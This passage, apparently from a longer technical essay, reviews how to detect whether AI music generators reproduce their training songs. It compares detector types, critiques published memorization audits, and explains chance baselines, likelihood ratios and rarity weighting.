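Some clips score high against almost anything, so raw scores can mislead. Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023), in *Generation or Replication*, corrected for this with a background set of 1,000 unrelated clips. They averaged an output's similarity to its five nearest neighbors in that set and subtracted half of that average from its score. For example, a generated lullaby that scores 0.90 against a training song but averages 0.88 against its background neighbors would get a corrected score of 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46. A more unusual output that scores 0.80 against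 a training song and averages 0.40 against its background neighbors would get 0.60 and rank above the lullaby.

### What each detector measures

**Audio fingerprinting**, the technique behind the song-recognition app Shazam, identifies a recording from fine details, such as the times and frequencies of the strongest peaks in the sound. It works well for finding a re-uploaded recording, but Barnett and colleagues ruled it out for their search because generators don't usually reproduce such details, even when the result sounds like a near-copy.

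**Spectrogram matching** is more tolerant of small differences in sound. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Bralios and colleagues used a coarse one, with 16 bands at 107 moments in a ten-second clip, and compared the resulting 1,712 numbers directly. But the method compares clips moment by moment, so the same passage would probably score badly if it started a second later in one clip than in the other.

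**Token matching** uses the codes that a generator produces. Meta's MusicGen team compared the first and coarsest layer of codec tokens position by position, and counted a match when at least 80 percent were identical. A short pause in the output would shift all the later tokens out of place. Similarly, one added passing note cut the metal band's PMI from 93 to 67 percent when the software could not insert a gap.

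Google's MusicLM paper also looked for approximate matches by comparing how often each token occurred in two passages, ignoring the order. By that measure, Ferrara's "senator" and "treason" are identical because they contain the same letters.

**General audio embeddings** come from networks trained on audio for other purposes. CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) was trained on recordings paired with written descriptions, and it places a clip near text that describes it. "A soft piano lullaby sung by a woman" describes Anna's record and the toy company's lullaby equally well, and few captions specify a melody. MERT was trained on music without captions. Kim and colleagues found that timbre largely determines both models' scores.

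**Version identification** looks for recordings of the same composition. The classic method, CoverID, measures how strongly each of the twelve pitch classes (C, C♯, D and so on) sounds at each moment, regardless of octave or instrument, then finds the stretches of two recordings that align best. Newer systems such as ByteCover2 and CLEWS are neural networks trained to give similar representations to different performances of a song. They learn to disregard timbre, key and tempo, which vary between performances, as a musicologist does when writing two melodies as scale numbers. These methods compare harmony as well as melody, so a stock chord progression can also produce a match.

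A program can also compare notes directly. *SSIMuse* (2025) adapts a measure of image similarity to MIDI files, which store pitches and durations instead of sound. It detects exact copies and copies played at a different speed, and it can handle music with several notes sounding at once, which many melody-based methods cannot. A tester would first have to transcribe a recording to MIDI, and transcription errors would lower the similarity score.

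On Anna's examples, the design of each detector leads one to expect roughly the following:

| Detector | What it compares | Near-exact copy of her recording | Metal cover | New lullaby in her style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Fine detail of the recording | Often missed | Missed | No match |
| Spectrogram | Energy by frequency and time | Found | Missed | Usually no match |
| Token match by position | Codes for the sound | Found if almost verbatim | Missed | No match |
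| CLAP, MERT | Overall sound, largely timbre | Found | Usually missed | Often a false match |
| CoverID, ByteCover2, CLEWS | Melody and harmony | Found | Found | No match unless the chords agree |

### What developers checked

Kim and colleagues compared six music generators whose developers had published memorization audits. The developers used quite different methods, so "no memorization found" means something different in each case.

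OpenAI's team relied on listening. According to *Jukebox* (2020), they prompted the model with artists and lyrics from the training data and found no output "noticeably similar to the original songs", although drum lines, bass lines or melodic intervals occasionally resembled the originals. They also had it continue 12-second clips of existing songs. The continuation was more likely to imitate the original tune when the clip contained singing, but even the closest imitations turned into new music after about 30 seconds. The model may have borrowed the tune from the clip, or it may have needed the clip to recall the song. Because the team knew which original to listen for each time, they could have missed a chorus from another song.

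The MusicLM team gave the model up to ten seconds of a training item and compared the next five seconds it generated with the real continuation. They compared semantic tokens, a coarse code for musical content from which a later stage of the model produces the sound. *MusicLM* (2023) reports exact matches in under 0.2 percent of cases. Approximate matches were more common, even without a prompt, and became more frequent with longer prompts.

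The closest approximate matches were monotonous. Their tokens had an average entropy of 1.0 bits, about the same as a passage that uses two tokens equally often. A typical passage had 4.6 bits, about the same as one that uses 24 tokens equally often. Two sustained drones would match in this way without any copying.

Like MusicLM's test, MusicGen's was a continuation test that compared each output only with the source of its prompt. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that this is narrower than a general test of whether a model reproduces protected music.

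*Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes how Stability AI's developers searched Stable Audio 2's training data to check for memorization. Because repetition makes memorization more likely, they used CLAP to find 5,566 repeated recordings in the data. They generated music from the prompts for those recordings and from 586 outside prompts, listened to the 50 outputs that CLAP placed closest to the training data, and found no memorization.

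In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) ran the same procedure on a smaller open model, using prompts from 4,549 repeated recordings and 11,000 random training prompts. They found notable similarities only in simple, well-defined sounds such as "storm" and "1000Hz".

Choosing the repeated recordings was sensible, but the rest of the procedure limits what the result can show. The listeners heard fewer than 1 percent of the Stable Audio 2 outputs, selected using CLAP, so a training melody in a new arrangement would probably not have made the top 50. The team also seems to have drawn one output per prompt, and a single draw has only a 0.6 percent chance of producing a song that appears once in 176 attempts.

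Stable Audio Open is even weaker evidence about songs, because about 97 percent of its training recordings came from Freesound, a library mostly of sound effects and short musical sounds, and the model can't sing intelligible words. Evans and colleagues add that it can't memorize anything longer than the 47 seconds it can generate, but most choruses are shorter.

The paper on YuE, an open song generator, searched the training set with ByteCover2, a version identification model, but reported only how the scores were distributed.

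| System | Searched the whole training set? | Detector | Criterion | Did anyone listen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | No | The developers' ears | Listener judgment | Yes |
| MusicLM | No | Semantic tokens | Threshold set on pairs known not to match | No |
| MusicGen | No | Codec tokens | 80% of tokens identical | No |
| Stable Audio 2 | Yes | CLAP | Threshold set by hand, 50 closest outputs | Yes |
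| Stable Audio Open | Yes | CLAP | Threshold set by hand, 50 closest outputs | Yes |
| YuE | Yes | ByteCover2 | None, distributions only | No |

None of the six teams searched the training set for matching compositions and then listened to the results, though Kim and colleagues did so for MixAudio. Combining these two steps is the method most likely to find a memorized tune in a new arrangement.

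### Spliced copies

Researchers can test what a detector can catch by making the copies themselves. Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* before releasing MiRA (Music Replication Assessment), an open tool for comparing a model's outputs with its training data.

They worked with 30-second song previews from Spotify in six genres: heavy metal, afrobeats, techno, dub, cumbia and bolero. For each genre, 400 songs stood in for the training data. The researchers cut an excerpt from one of these songs and inserted it at a random point in a different song of the same genre. The excerpts lasted 1.5, 3, 4.5, 7.5 or 15 seconds, or 5 to 50 percent of the clip. The team made ten copies per song at each length, for a total of 120,000 spliced clips. As a baseline, they compared the 400 songs with one another.

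They tested five metrics:

- **CLAP and DEfNet**, which is another embedding model that its developers trained for music similarity, distinguished the copies from the baseline at 5 percent in every genre. Their scores also rose with the length of the excerpt.
- **CoverID** did so at 5 percent in afrobeats, cumbia and techno, and at 10 percent in the other three.
- **KL divergence**, which compares the labels that an audio classifier assigns to two clips, differed from the baseline at 5 percent but hardly distinguished short excerpts from long ones. In dub, the copies looked less similar to their sources on average than unrelated songs did.
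- **Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD)** failed. It rated the baseline as more similar than any of the copies.

FAD's failure is unsurprising because it measures the distance between the overall embedding distributions of two collections of audio. Developers use it to judge whether generated music sounds realistic. A model could reproduce one training song in every thousand outputs without changing the FAD score much. Batlle-Roca and colleagues left FAD out of the tool but noted that a version based on other embeddings might work better.

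The 5 percent figures show only that the average score of thousands of spliced pairs differed significantly from that of the baseline pairs. With samples that large, a tiny difference can be significant even though the scores of copies and unrelated songs overlap almost completely. The researchers also compared each spliced clip only with the song it came from, whereas in a search the true source has to outscore all the other songs.

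A splice is also unusually easy to detect because the excerpt is the same audio as the source. Everything matches, including the voice, key, tempo, words and room echo, so a detector that responds to any of these could find the copy. A re-performed melody, by contrast, keeps only the relations between its notes. Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprinting might be enough to detect splices. They did not test pitch shifts, reverberation or real model outputs, and name all three as future work.

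Barnett and colleagues did alter the sound of clips from the training data of VampNet, an open music generator, and checked how often a search of all five million clips still returned the original. They searched with CLAP and with CLMR, an embedding model trained on music to recognize altered excerpts of the same recording. Both models usually found the original after a pitch shift of up to three semitones but did badly when the speed changed by more than 10 percent. The metal band plays Anna's song four semitones higher, at twice the speed and on different instruments, so its version is well outside the range in which these embeddings worked.

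They also tested splices in three-second clips. The original had to fill 50 to 60 percent of the clip before CLMR consistently returned it among the top results, and more than 80 percent for CLAP. MiRA's 5 percent was of a 30-second clip, which is 1.5 seconds, or half of a three-second clip. A brief copy fills more of a short window, which can make it much easier to find, but a short window also leaves less music for telling a copied phrase from a common one.

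### Five million clips

Barnett and colleagues hoped to find near-copies and also show users which songs had influenced an output, so they tested whether the embeddings agree with human listeners. They sorted training clips into four levels of similarity to a target clip, from very close to random. For each embedding model, 150 listeners recruited online heard the target and two other clips and chose the one that sounded more like the target.

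The listeners mostly agreed with the scores. When one of the clips came from the closest level, they chose it 97.4 percent of the time for CLAP and 93.2 percent for CLMR. Agreement was lowest when the clips came from the two middle levels, at 73.3 percent for CLAP and 71.6 percent for CLMR.

That supports using the embeddings to measure general resemblance, but listeners weren't asked about copying, and the toy company's lullaby would probably score higher than the metal cover on the question they were asked. Barnett and colleagues say they don't intend the method for identifying copyright infringement.

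They then generated 10,000 clips with VampNet from 1,000 ten-second prompts. For 32 percent of the outputs, the nearest training clip had a CLMR similarity of at least 0.875, the level that listeners had found closest, and for 0.9 percent it was at least 0.955. The researchers inferred that small sets of training songs were highly influential at least 30 percent of the time.

Their own figures give reasons to doubt this. In a sample of ordinary training clips, the hundredth-closest other clip had an average CLAP similarity of 0.878, while the closest clip to a VampNet output averaged only 0.795. The outputs did a little better by CLMR, where their closest clip averaged 0.846, between the averages for a training clip's fifth-closest neighbor (0.872) and its hundredth-closest (0.800). Most music has near neighbors among five million short clips, and the outputs were no closer to the training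 data than much of that data is to itself.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team retrained VampNet on 30,550 songs instead of 795,000, with the same number of training steps, so each song came up about 26 times as often. More repetition should increase memorization, but the average similarity to the nearest clip barely rose, from 0.846 to 0.850 with CLMR and from 0.795 to 0.804 with CLAP. Perhaps 30,550 songs are still too many for this model to memorize. Or perhaps the score mainly measures how common a style is and would miss a modest rise in copying.

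### Fewer training clips, more copies

Bralios and colleagues did find a strong effect of training-set size, though with everyday sounds rather than music. They studied TANGO, a diffusion model that its developers had trained on about 45,000 captioned clips of sounds such as snoring and cheering crowds. They trained two more versions on 1,000 and 5,000 clips, for as many steps as the original. They then prompted each version with its own training captions, used spectrograms and CLAP to search for matches, and checked the matches by hand. They counted an output as a copy only if it contained a complex pattern nearly identical to one in the training clip, which excluded steady noise and constant tones.

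With 1,000 training clips, more than 90 percent of the outputs were almost identical to one of them, and both methods found these copies easily. With 5,000, each method flagged 178 outputs, and the researchers confirmed 31 of the spectrogram matches and 28 of the CLAP matches as copies. With all 45,000, each method flagged 2,278 outputs, but only about a dozen of each method's matches looked like copies. The paper's overall estimate for the full model is 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 outputs.

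At 5,000 clips, the two methods agreed on only two of the confirmed copies. One of the paper's examples suggests why. For an output containing sneezing, CLAP returned a training clip with a sneeze at the same moment, while the spectrogram method returned a clip of a burp. The spectrogram score depends on when energy occurs and at which frequencies, while the CLAP score depends mostly on the kind of sound.

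Together the methods found 57 different copies. Ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and their formula gives 31 × 28 / 2, or about 430 copies among the 5,000 outputs. This is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the two methods find copies independently, and these two respond to different features. Still, an overlap of only two copies suggests that both methods missed many. The paper concludes that spectrograms are more robust, mainly because they separated copies from other outputs more cleanly in the 1,000-clip model. The 5,000-clip results better support using both methods, which the paper suggests as future work.

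### Lowering the score

A program that can measure similarity to the training data can also steer a generator away from that data. *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models Through Anti-Memorization Guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025) tries this with Stable Audio Open. At each step of noise removal, the program estimates the finished clip and uses CLAP to find its nearest neighbor among 6,000 training clips. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, the program weakens the prompt's influence, steers away from the neighbor's caption, and changes the clip directly to lower its CLAP similarity to the neighbor.

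The team tested the guidance on 60 training examples that they considered especially likely to trigger memorization. Average CLAP similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.40. The direct intervention alone lowered it to 0.41, while weakening the prompt alone left it at 0.69. MERT similarity, which the guidance did not target, fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Kim and colleagues note that unrelated music also scores high on raw MERT similarity, so that drop is hard to interpret without a baseline of unrelated clips.

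The guidance also made the outputs match their prompts less closely. Prompt adherence, also measured with CLAP, fell from 0.32 to 0.14. If a user requests a piano lullaby and gets something else, the output will sound less like the piano lullabies in the training data, whether or not the model would have copied any of them.

It's also unclear how much copying there was to prevent. Evans and colleagues had listened to this model's closest outputs and found no memorization. In Barnett and colleagues' data, random pairs of music clips had an average CLAP similarity of 0.51, and the 10,000 nearest neighbors of a clip averaged 0.815. The unguided score of 0.69 falls between the two, but the comparison is rough because the clips differ in length and content. Messina and colleagues do show one unguided output that follows a training clip almost moment by moment, so some of the 60 may well have been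 copies.

The paper reports no listening test and no count of copies before and after the guidance. The large drop is in the CLAP score, which the guidance was built to lower. If the guidance turned a copy of Anna's record into the metal version, the CLAP score would fall sharply even though the output kept her melody. The guidance did not use MERT, but MERT scores also depend largely on timbre. A version-identification system such as CLEWS would be a better check, along with listeners who did not know which outputs had received the guidance.

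## Ruling out coincidence and common musical material

The closest recording in the training data may resemble an output by coincidence, so the tester has to decide whether the match is closer than chance would produce. Forensic musicologists deal with coincidence through filtration and prior art, and both depend on how common the shared material is. An expert who calls a figure commonplace means that many unrelated songs contain it, but experts rarely say how many. In *Selle v. Gibb*, nobody knew how often unrelated pop songs share 24 of 34 notes. A tester with a large enough collection of music can measure how often such matches occur.

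### The chance baseline

A chance baseline is the set of similarity scores between pieces whose composers did not copy from each other. Suppose a generated lullaby has a percent melodic identity (PMI) of 80 percent with Anna's song. The tester collects 400 lullabies by writers who didn't know one another's work and scores all 79,800 pairs (400 × 399 / 2) with the same software and settings. If 80 pairs score 80 percent or higher, about 1 in 1,000 pairs of unrelated lullabies matches this closely.

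Batlle-Roca and colleagues built a baseline of this kind for each of their six genres. They count 400 × 400 = 160,000 comparisons per genre, which includes every pair twice and every song compared with itself. A tester should delete the 400 self-comparisons, because their perfect scores would otherwise fill the top 0.25 percent of the baseline, the range a suspected copy is judged against. For audits of real models, they suggest a control group of songs that the model was not trained on but that share a trait with the training songs, such as genre. They let the user choose the threshold.

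The choice of comparison pairs can matter as much as the choice of similarity measure. *MusicLM* sets its threshold using mismatched pairs, made by shuffling its examples. Shuffling might pair a string quartet with a techno track. Two lullabies will nearly always look more alike than that, so a threshold from shuffled pairs would make ordinary lullabies look suspicious.

Genre is only a rough match, and a tester can choose comparison tracks that are closer in content. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) paired 100 tracks from the training data of Stable Audio Open with music that the model generated from matching prompts. For comparison, it used 100 pairs built from similar tracks outside the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and the training pairs averaged 7.44, higher than the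 outside pairs. Only the gap between the two groups is informative. The 7.44 average is close to the 8 to 10 range that Gemini's instructions defined as clear evidence of memorization, but those instructions also introduced one file as potential training data and asked for signs of leakage, which may have raised every score.

Songs that are certainly independent are hard to find because songwriters hear each other's work. Frieler and Riedemann (2009), in *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, instead asked participants to invent short, catchy melodies over a backing track with the chords I, VI, IV and V (C, A minor, F and G in C major). Even people without musical training can do this quickly, according to Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie* ("New Developments in Forensic Music Psychology"). A tester could create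 a baseline for Anna's song the same way, by giving her chords and tempo to a hundred people who have never heard her melody. They could not borrow from it, though some might unconsciously borrow from the same old hit.

### The likelihood ratio

A match that occurs once in 1,000 unrelated pairs does not mean that the odds of copying are 1,000 to 1. The tester also needs to know how often real copies match this closely. The likelihood ratio combines the two:

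likelihood ratio = P(this similarity, if the model copied the song) / P(this similarity, if the two works only share a style)

The baseline is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. To estimate the numerator, the tester needs known copies, such as cover versions of other lullabies or outputs from a model deliberately trained to memorize. Suppose that 80 percent of these copies have a PMI of 80 percent or higher, while the rest score lower because they have too many added notes. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.001 = 800, so a match this close is 800 times as likely if the model copied the song than if it didn't.

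The same calculation shows why a high timbre score can provide almost no evidence of copying. Suppose the lullaby also gets a near-maximum score from CLAP. If 90 percent of copies score that high, but so do 60 percent of unrelated piano lullabies, the ratio is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

Most audits estimate only how much similarity to expect without copying. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) also tested deliberate copying. The researchers compared two-bar stretches of generated melody with the training set and recorded the closest match. They ran the same test on human pieces from outside the training set and on a "copy-bot", a program that assembles a piece by copying a different part of the training set in each bar. The generated melodies scored about the same as the human pieces, and the researchers concluded that the risk of copying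 was very low. The copy-bot is a valuable check because, without it, a measure that missed every copy would also produce reassuring scores. But the researchers reported averages, and one copied chorus among many original ones would hardly change an average.

To get from the likelihood ratio to a conclusion, the tester multiplies it by the odds of copying before the comparison:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

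Access belongs in the prior odds. If Anna's song is in the training data and the prompt contained its title, the tester might start at 1 to 10, and a likelihood ratio of 800 would raise that to 80 to 1. If the song was never released, the prior odds are close to zero, and even a large ratio may not be enough. The inverse ratio rule, which the Ninth Circuit abolished, was sensible in letting access count this way.

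The formula compares only memorization and shared style, but a common earlier source is often a possible explanation too. If Anna's song and the model's output both contain a phrase taken from an old hymn, they will be far more similar than a shared style predicts, and the ratio will wrongly favor memorization of her song. The analyst therefore has to search for earlier sources before applying the formula.

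### Why counting melodies misleads

Counting the possible melodies is a tempting way to get the bottom number without collecting any songs. Lawyer Damien Riehl and programmer Noah Rubin wrote software that generated every sequence of twelve notes drawn from eight pitches. There are 8¹², or 68,719,476,736, such sequences, and generating them at the reported rate of 300,000 a second would take under three days. Riehl and Rubin put the melodies in the public domain to help songwriters defend themselves against copyright suits. Riehl's *All the Music* puts the catalog at 471 billion melodies and describes it as effectively every melody that anyone has written or ever could. The technology site Input points out that the original set leaves out many combinations of notes and rhythms.

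If songwriters picked each note at random from eight equally likely pitches, two of them would write the same twelve notes only once in 68.7 billion tries. The real chance is higher because melodies mostly repeat notes or move by step, and they tend to start on a note of the home chord.

A simple model with invented percentages shows how much this matters. Suppose a melody starts on 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability. Each later note repeats the previous one 30 percent of the time, steps down 30 percent, steps up 20 percent, and jumps to each of the other five pitches 4 percent of the time. If two melodies agree so far, the chance that they agree on the next note is

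0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.04² = 0.228

which is almost twice the one-in-eight chance of the die. Over twelve notes the difference compounds. The chance that two such melodies are identical is 1/3 × 0.228¹¹, or about 1 in 35 million, which makes a coincidence about 2,000 times as likely as the simple count suggests. Two songs over the same chords would coincide more often still, because both writers would favor the notes of those chords.

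Frieler and Müllensiefen found in one study that pop melodies consisted entirely of short snippets that also occur in many other songs, especially when they ignored rhythm. *MIDI-GPT* (2025), a paper on a system that writes music for several instruments as notes, reports that most one-bar excerpts for a single instrument already appear in the system's training data. Exact duplicates became much rarer as the excerpts got longer. A one-bar match with a training song is therefore nearly worthless as evidence of memorization, even though the number of possible bars is enormous.

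A songwriter's lawyer may want to use prior art to show that a phrase already existed, but a tester needs to know how often people use the phrase. Riehl's catalog contains every phrase exactly once, so it makes them all look equally common.

### Weighting by rarity

Matches in common figures should count for less, and the model above can estimate how much less. The six notes that "Dark Horse" shares with "Joyful Noise", 3-3-3-3-2-2, use only repeated notes and one step down. Their probability is 1/3 × 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 1,200. A jagged line of the same length, 1-5-2-1-6-3, has four jumps and a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. PMI would count a match in either as six matching notes, and the counting argument would give both a probability of 1 in 8⁶, or about 1 in 262,000. Under the model, the jagged match is about 3,000 times less likely to occur by coincidence.

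Rarity is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If a fraction f of unrelated songs contain a figure, and a copy would certainly contain it, the ratio for that figure is 1/f. Researchers often take the logarithm and call it the information content, measured in bits:

information = log₂(1 / f)

A shared musical figure that appears in half of all songs provides 1 bit of evidence for copying, and a figure that appears in one song in a thousand provides about 10 bits. Adding the bits for several figures is the same as multiplying their likelihood ratios. The sum is valid only if the figures occur independently, so counting two overlapping figures separately overstates the evidence.

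The idea goes back several decades. *A computational analysis on the relationship between melodic originality and thematic fame* (2022) explains how the psychologist Dean Simonton measured a melody's originality from its first six notes. He looked up the probability of each of the five transitions between neighboring notes, averaged them and subtracted the average from 1. With the invented percentages, "Dark Horse" would score 0.70 and the jagged line 0.91. Averaging makes the gap look modest. The 2022 paper extends the calculation to all the notes in a piece but still considers only two notes at a time, because longer sequences require much more data.

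Frieler and Müllensiefen propose averaging the information content of a melody's parts, measured against a large collection, to help judge whether the melody is individual enough to deserve protection. They add that the psychological basis of such methods still needs more solid experiments. Their average suits that legal question, because a short melody can be as individual as a long one. Evidence of copying should grow with the length of the match, so a memorization test should add up the information content of the shared passage rather than average it. In the model, the fourteen-note first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is about 4,600 times rarer than its first seven notes, C C G G A A G, even though the second half of the line is only a stepwise descent.

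The rarity-weighted score of Pendzich and Müllensiefen uses the same principle, turning a judgment that musicologists already make into a calculation. Some listeners in the audit by Kim and colleagues called a shared chord progression "commonplace". A program would give such a progression few bits, so the score would depend mostly on the rest of the match.

### Five billion comparisons

A forensic expert normally compares one named pair of songs. An audit that searches for unknown sources compares every output with every training song, so it can find many matches that are very unlikely in any single pair. If a match of a certain strength occurs by chance in one of every 100 million unrelated pairs, an audit of one billion such pairs would find about ten by chance.

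| Test | Comparisons | Chance matches to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One output against one named song | 1 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 outputs against one named song | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| One output against 5 million songs | 5 million | 0.05 |
| 1,000 outputs against 5 million songs | 5 billion | 50 |

The same match would be near-conclusive in the first test, but in the last it would be one of about 50 coincidental matches. An output Anna gets by prompting for her own song is therefore stronger evidence than an identical output a developer finds in a search.

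The odds formula gives the same result. If one output in ten copies a song, and all 5 million songs are equally likely sources, the odds that a particular output copied a particular song start at about 1 to 50 million. A likelihood ratio of 800 raises them only to about 1 to 62,500.

The mistake about counting melodies greatly changes how many matches should occur by chance in the audit. If coincidences on twelve notes occurred once in 68.7 billion pairs, the expected number would be 0.07, and any match would be strong evidence of copying. At the model's rate of 1 in 35 million, the expected number is about 144. Even a match as long as the first line of "Twinkle" would occur by chance about seven times. Reducing the expected number below 0.01 would require 19 matching notes. These figures assume that each song contains one melody in a fixed position. A real search tries many positions in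 each song, so it needs longer matches.

A similarity threshold set for comparing single pairs is too loose for searching a large catalog. *MusicLM*'s threshold wrongly matched fewer than 0.01 percent of unrelated pairs, which is a low rate for an audit that compared each output only with the source of its prompt. In a search of 5 million songs, the same rate would allow up to 500 false matches for every output.

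Barnett and colleagues' data show how large the effect is. Two random clips from VampNet's training data had an average CLMR similarity of 0.151, and an output and its own prompt averaged 0.166. An output and its nearest neighbor among 5 million clips averaged 0.846. The right comparison for 0.846 is the similarity between a human recording from outside the training data and its nearest neighbor among the same clips, but Barnett and colleagues did not run that search.

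Kim and colleagues came closer to doing so, and their method doesn't require estimating tiny probabilities. They calibrated the whole search at once, using 497 stems generated from the prompts of tracks that MixAudio had never trained on. They searched the entire training set with each stem and recorded its best match. They set the threshold at the 25th-closest of these matches, so 5 percent of the stems passed. They then searched with 497 stems generated from the prompts of training tracks. If the model had copied no more from training prompts than from unseen ones, about 25 of these would pass. The actual numbers were 34 with musicDNA (their own version-identification model), 35 with CLEWS, 31 with CLAP and 24 with MERT.

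Listeners confirmed 20 of musicDNA's 34 matches as reproductions, although the stems from training tracks had only nine more matches than the 25 in the baseline. The gap was small because the company's catalog contained some recordings twice. A few of the supposedly unseen tracks therefore had a duplicate in the training data, and nine of the 25 matches that set the threshold were themselves reproductions. Without them, the baseline has 16 chance matches, close to the 14 among stems from training tracks, so copying explains the difference between the groups. The contamination also made the threshold stricter than intended, so the audit may have missed weaker copies.

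Five percent is a lenient threshold, chosen to give listeners a manageable number of candidates. A tester who wanted fewer than one false match in 1,000 outputs would need well over 1,000 baseline pieces just to locate the threshold.

Human disputes also involve a search, though nobody records it. Millions of people hear a hit song, including thousands of songwriters, and the songwriter whose work happens to resemble it most is likely to sue. The expert compares only one pair of songs, but that pair reached him because it was unusually similar, so a baseline of random pairs will overstate the evidence. Proof of access helps correct for this, because the defendant will never have heard most of the songs that resemble the hit by chance.

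### A threshold from human composers

*Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much* (Yin, Reuben and colleagues, 2022) is the most developed attempt to judge a model against a baseline. Its "originality report" starts from a similarity score computed on notes. A program plots each excerpt as points on a grid of time and pitch, slides one plot over the other until as many points as possible coincide, and divides the number of coinciding points by the number in the larger excerpt. One bar of a Mozart quartet shares 15 points with a 19-point bar of Haydn, which gives 79 percent. When the program includes the bar before, the similarity drops to 18 points out of 52, or 35 percent. An excerpt's originality is 1 minus its highest similarity to anything in the reference collection, so calculating it requires searching that collection.

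Yin and colleagues based their baseline on 71 fast first movements of string quartets by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven. They drew 50 four-bar excerpts from seven movements and searched for them in the other 64. The excerpts' average originality was 0.699, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.672 to 0.725. They then trained two systems on the 64 movements and gave their outputs the same test. MAIA Markov, an older kind of program without a neural network, stayed within the interval, while Music Transformer, a neural network from Google, averaged below it. The gap appeared again with a larger collection of piano performances and a different similarity score. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded a music collective with an interest in MAIA Markov.

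The design is good because it compares the model with composers who worked in the same style and borrowed from each other and themselves. But the interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average human score, not the range of human scores. With 50 excerpts, its width implies that the scores of individual human excerpts have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10, so many excerpts by Haydn would fall below 0.672. Researchers can use the interval to show that a model's average is low, but not to identify a copied passage.

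MAIA Markov's lowest-scoring example had an originality of 42.9 percent, nearly three standard deviations below the human average. One score that low would be surprising among 50 excerpts, but less surprising among the many overlapping windows of 30 generated pieces. An output from an overtrained version of Music Transformer scored 9.9 percent against a Beethoven quartet. That is six standard deviations below the average, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

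A third example, from the version of Music Transformer that standard practice would select as the best, scored 48.8 percent against a Mozart quartet. Yin and colleagues found that most of the low scores at that stage came from the model repeating a single note, as Classical quartets often do. The version's low average therefore mostly reflected dull music. With further training, the copied passages became more distinctive while the scores stayed about the same. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores distinctiveness, and they propose weighting note patterns by how often they occur in the collection.

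### A threshold from court cases

In *Analysis of the Originality of Gen-AI Song Audio*, Fotedar and Collins (2024) derived a similarity threshold by comparing the audio of human song pairs that had been the subject of copyright disputes. Participants then sent the same eight prompts to a music generator, and the researchers compared all the returned songs with one another. They scored each pair by the highest correlation between any two eight-beat stretches, and 54 percent of the pairs exceeded the threshold. Prompts that named a genre or a song title were the most likely to produce such pairs.

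The result suggests that the generator gives different users rather similar music for the same request, which is what the study was designed to test. It is much weaker evidence of copying. The study compared the outputs with each other instead of with the training data, so two outputs could exceed the threshold because they share a drum pattern, or because both reproduce the same training song. The highest of many correlations will also be high for almost any pair. A three-minute song at 120 beats per minute contains 45 separate eight-beat stretches, so two such songs offer 2,025 combinations, even before counting overlapping stretches.

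Disputed pairs are also a questionable source for a threshold, because a dispute means only that somebody found two songs similar enough to sue over, and many such suits fail. If unrelated songs in the same genre also exceed the threshold half the time, 54 percent is unremarkable. Yin's team measured ordinary human similarity but not copies, while Fotedar and Collins started with disputed songs and had no group of unrelated ones. A likelihood ratio requires both known copies and known non-copies, scored the same way.

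### Formulaic genres and reference collections

A same-genre baseline can hide copying in genres where many melodies are alike. Suppose that one in five unrelated pairs of twelve-bar blues melodies reaches a PMI of 80 percent. A copy with that score gets a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.2 = 5, even if the model reproduced the melody from a particular record. A broader baseline wouldn't fix this. Comparing blues songs with all other music would raise the ratio, but only by treating features common to the blues as evidence of copying. The low ratio is accurate, because the melody alone isn't enough to distinguish a copy from another blues.

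The tester can look for evidence outside the formula. A guitar solo, an odd turn of phrase or a wrong note carried over from one recording may be rare even in the blues. The tester can also change the prompt or the training data, because a common formula should still appear after either change. Kim and colleagues found one reproduction of music from outside the inputs, and it stopped recurring when they removed the context. Shared style alone would not explain that, however ordinary the music. The tester can also insert known copies into songs of the same genre and report how many the method catches, so that readers can judge whether a finding of no copying reflects a weak test.

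The genre may also contain a lot of real copying. Blues singers reuse each other's verses, and Haydn borrowed from himself. A baseline built from such music reflects how much borrowing musicians accept from one another. That may be a reasonable standard for a generator, but to measure the rate of coincidence, a tester has to remove covers and known borrowings first.

Rarity has a similar weakness, because it depends on the reference collection. A figure that occurs in 2 of 10,000 pop songs and 300 of 10,000 Irish reels has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 by the first collection and 33 by the second. The ideal collection for a human songwriter would be everything he has heard, which nobody can reconstruct, but for a model it is the training data. A developer can count how often a figure occurs there, so in this respect the method suits models better than people. An outsider has to use several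 public collections and should report the whole range of results, including the one least favorable to the accusation.

Even the training data can mislead if the tester counts recordings instead of compositions. The many covers and karaoke tracks of "Johnny B. Goode" would make its opening look like a common figure, so the weighting would discount a match to it, even though the song is one of those a model is most likely to have memorized. The tester has to group all versions of a song and count them as one.

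At the other extreme, a figure may not occur in the collection. The formula would then give it infinite weight, even though the collection may just be too small. If none of 10,000 songs contains the figure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 songs in general do. A match in that figure therefore supports a ratio of about 3,300 at most, which is more than enough for Anna's single comparison but far too low for an audit that makes 5 billion.

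## Judging the matches by ear

Scores from a search of the training data don't establish which matches contain copying, so people have to listen to them. Most people in Lund's experiment gave opposite answers about the same notes depending on the performance, so a panel's listening procedure should be chosen as carefully as the detector.

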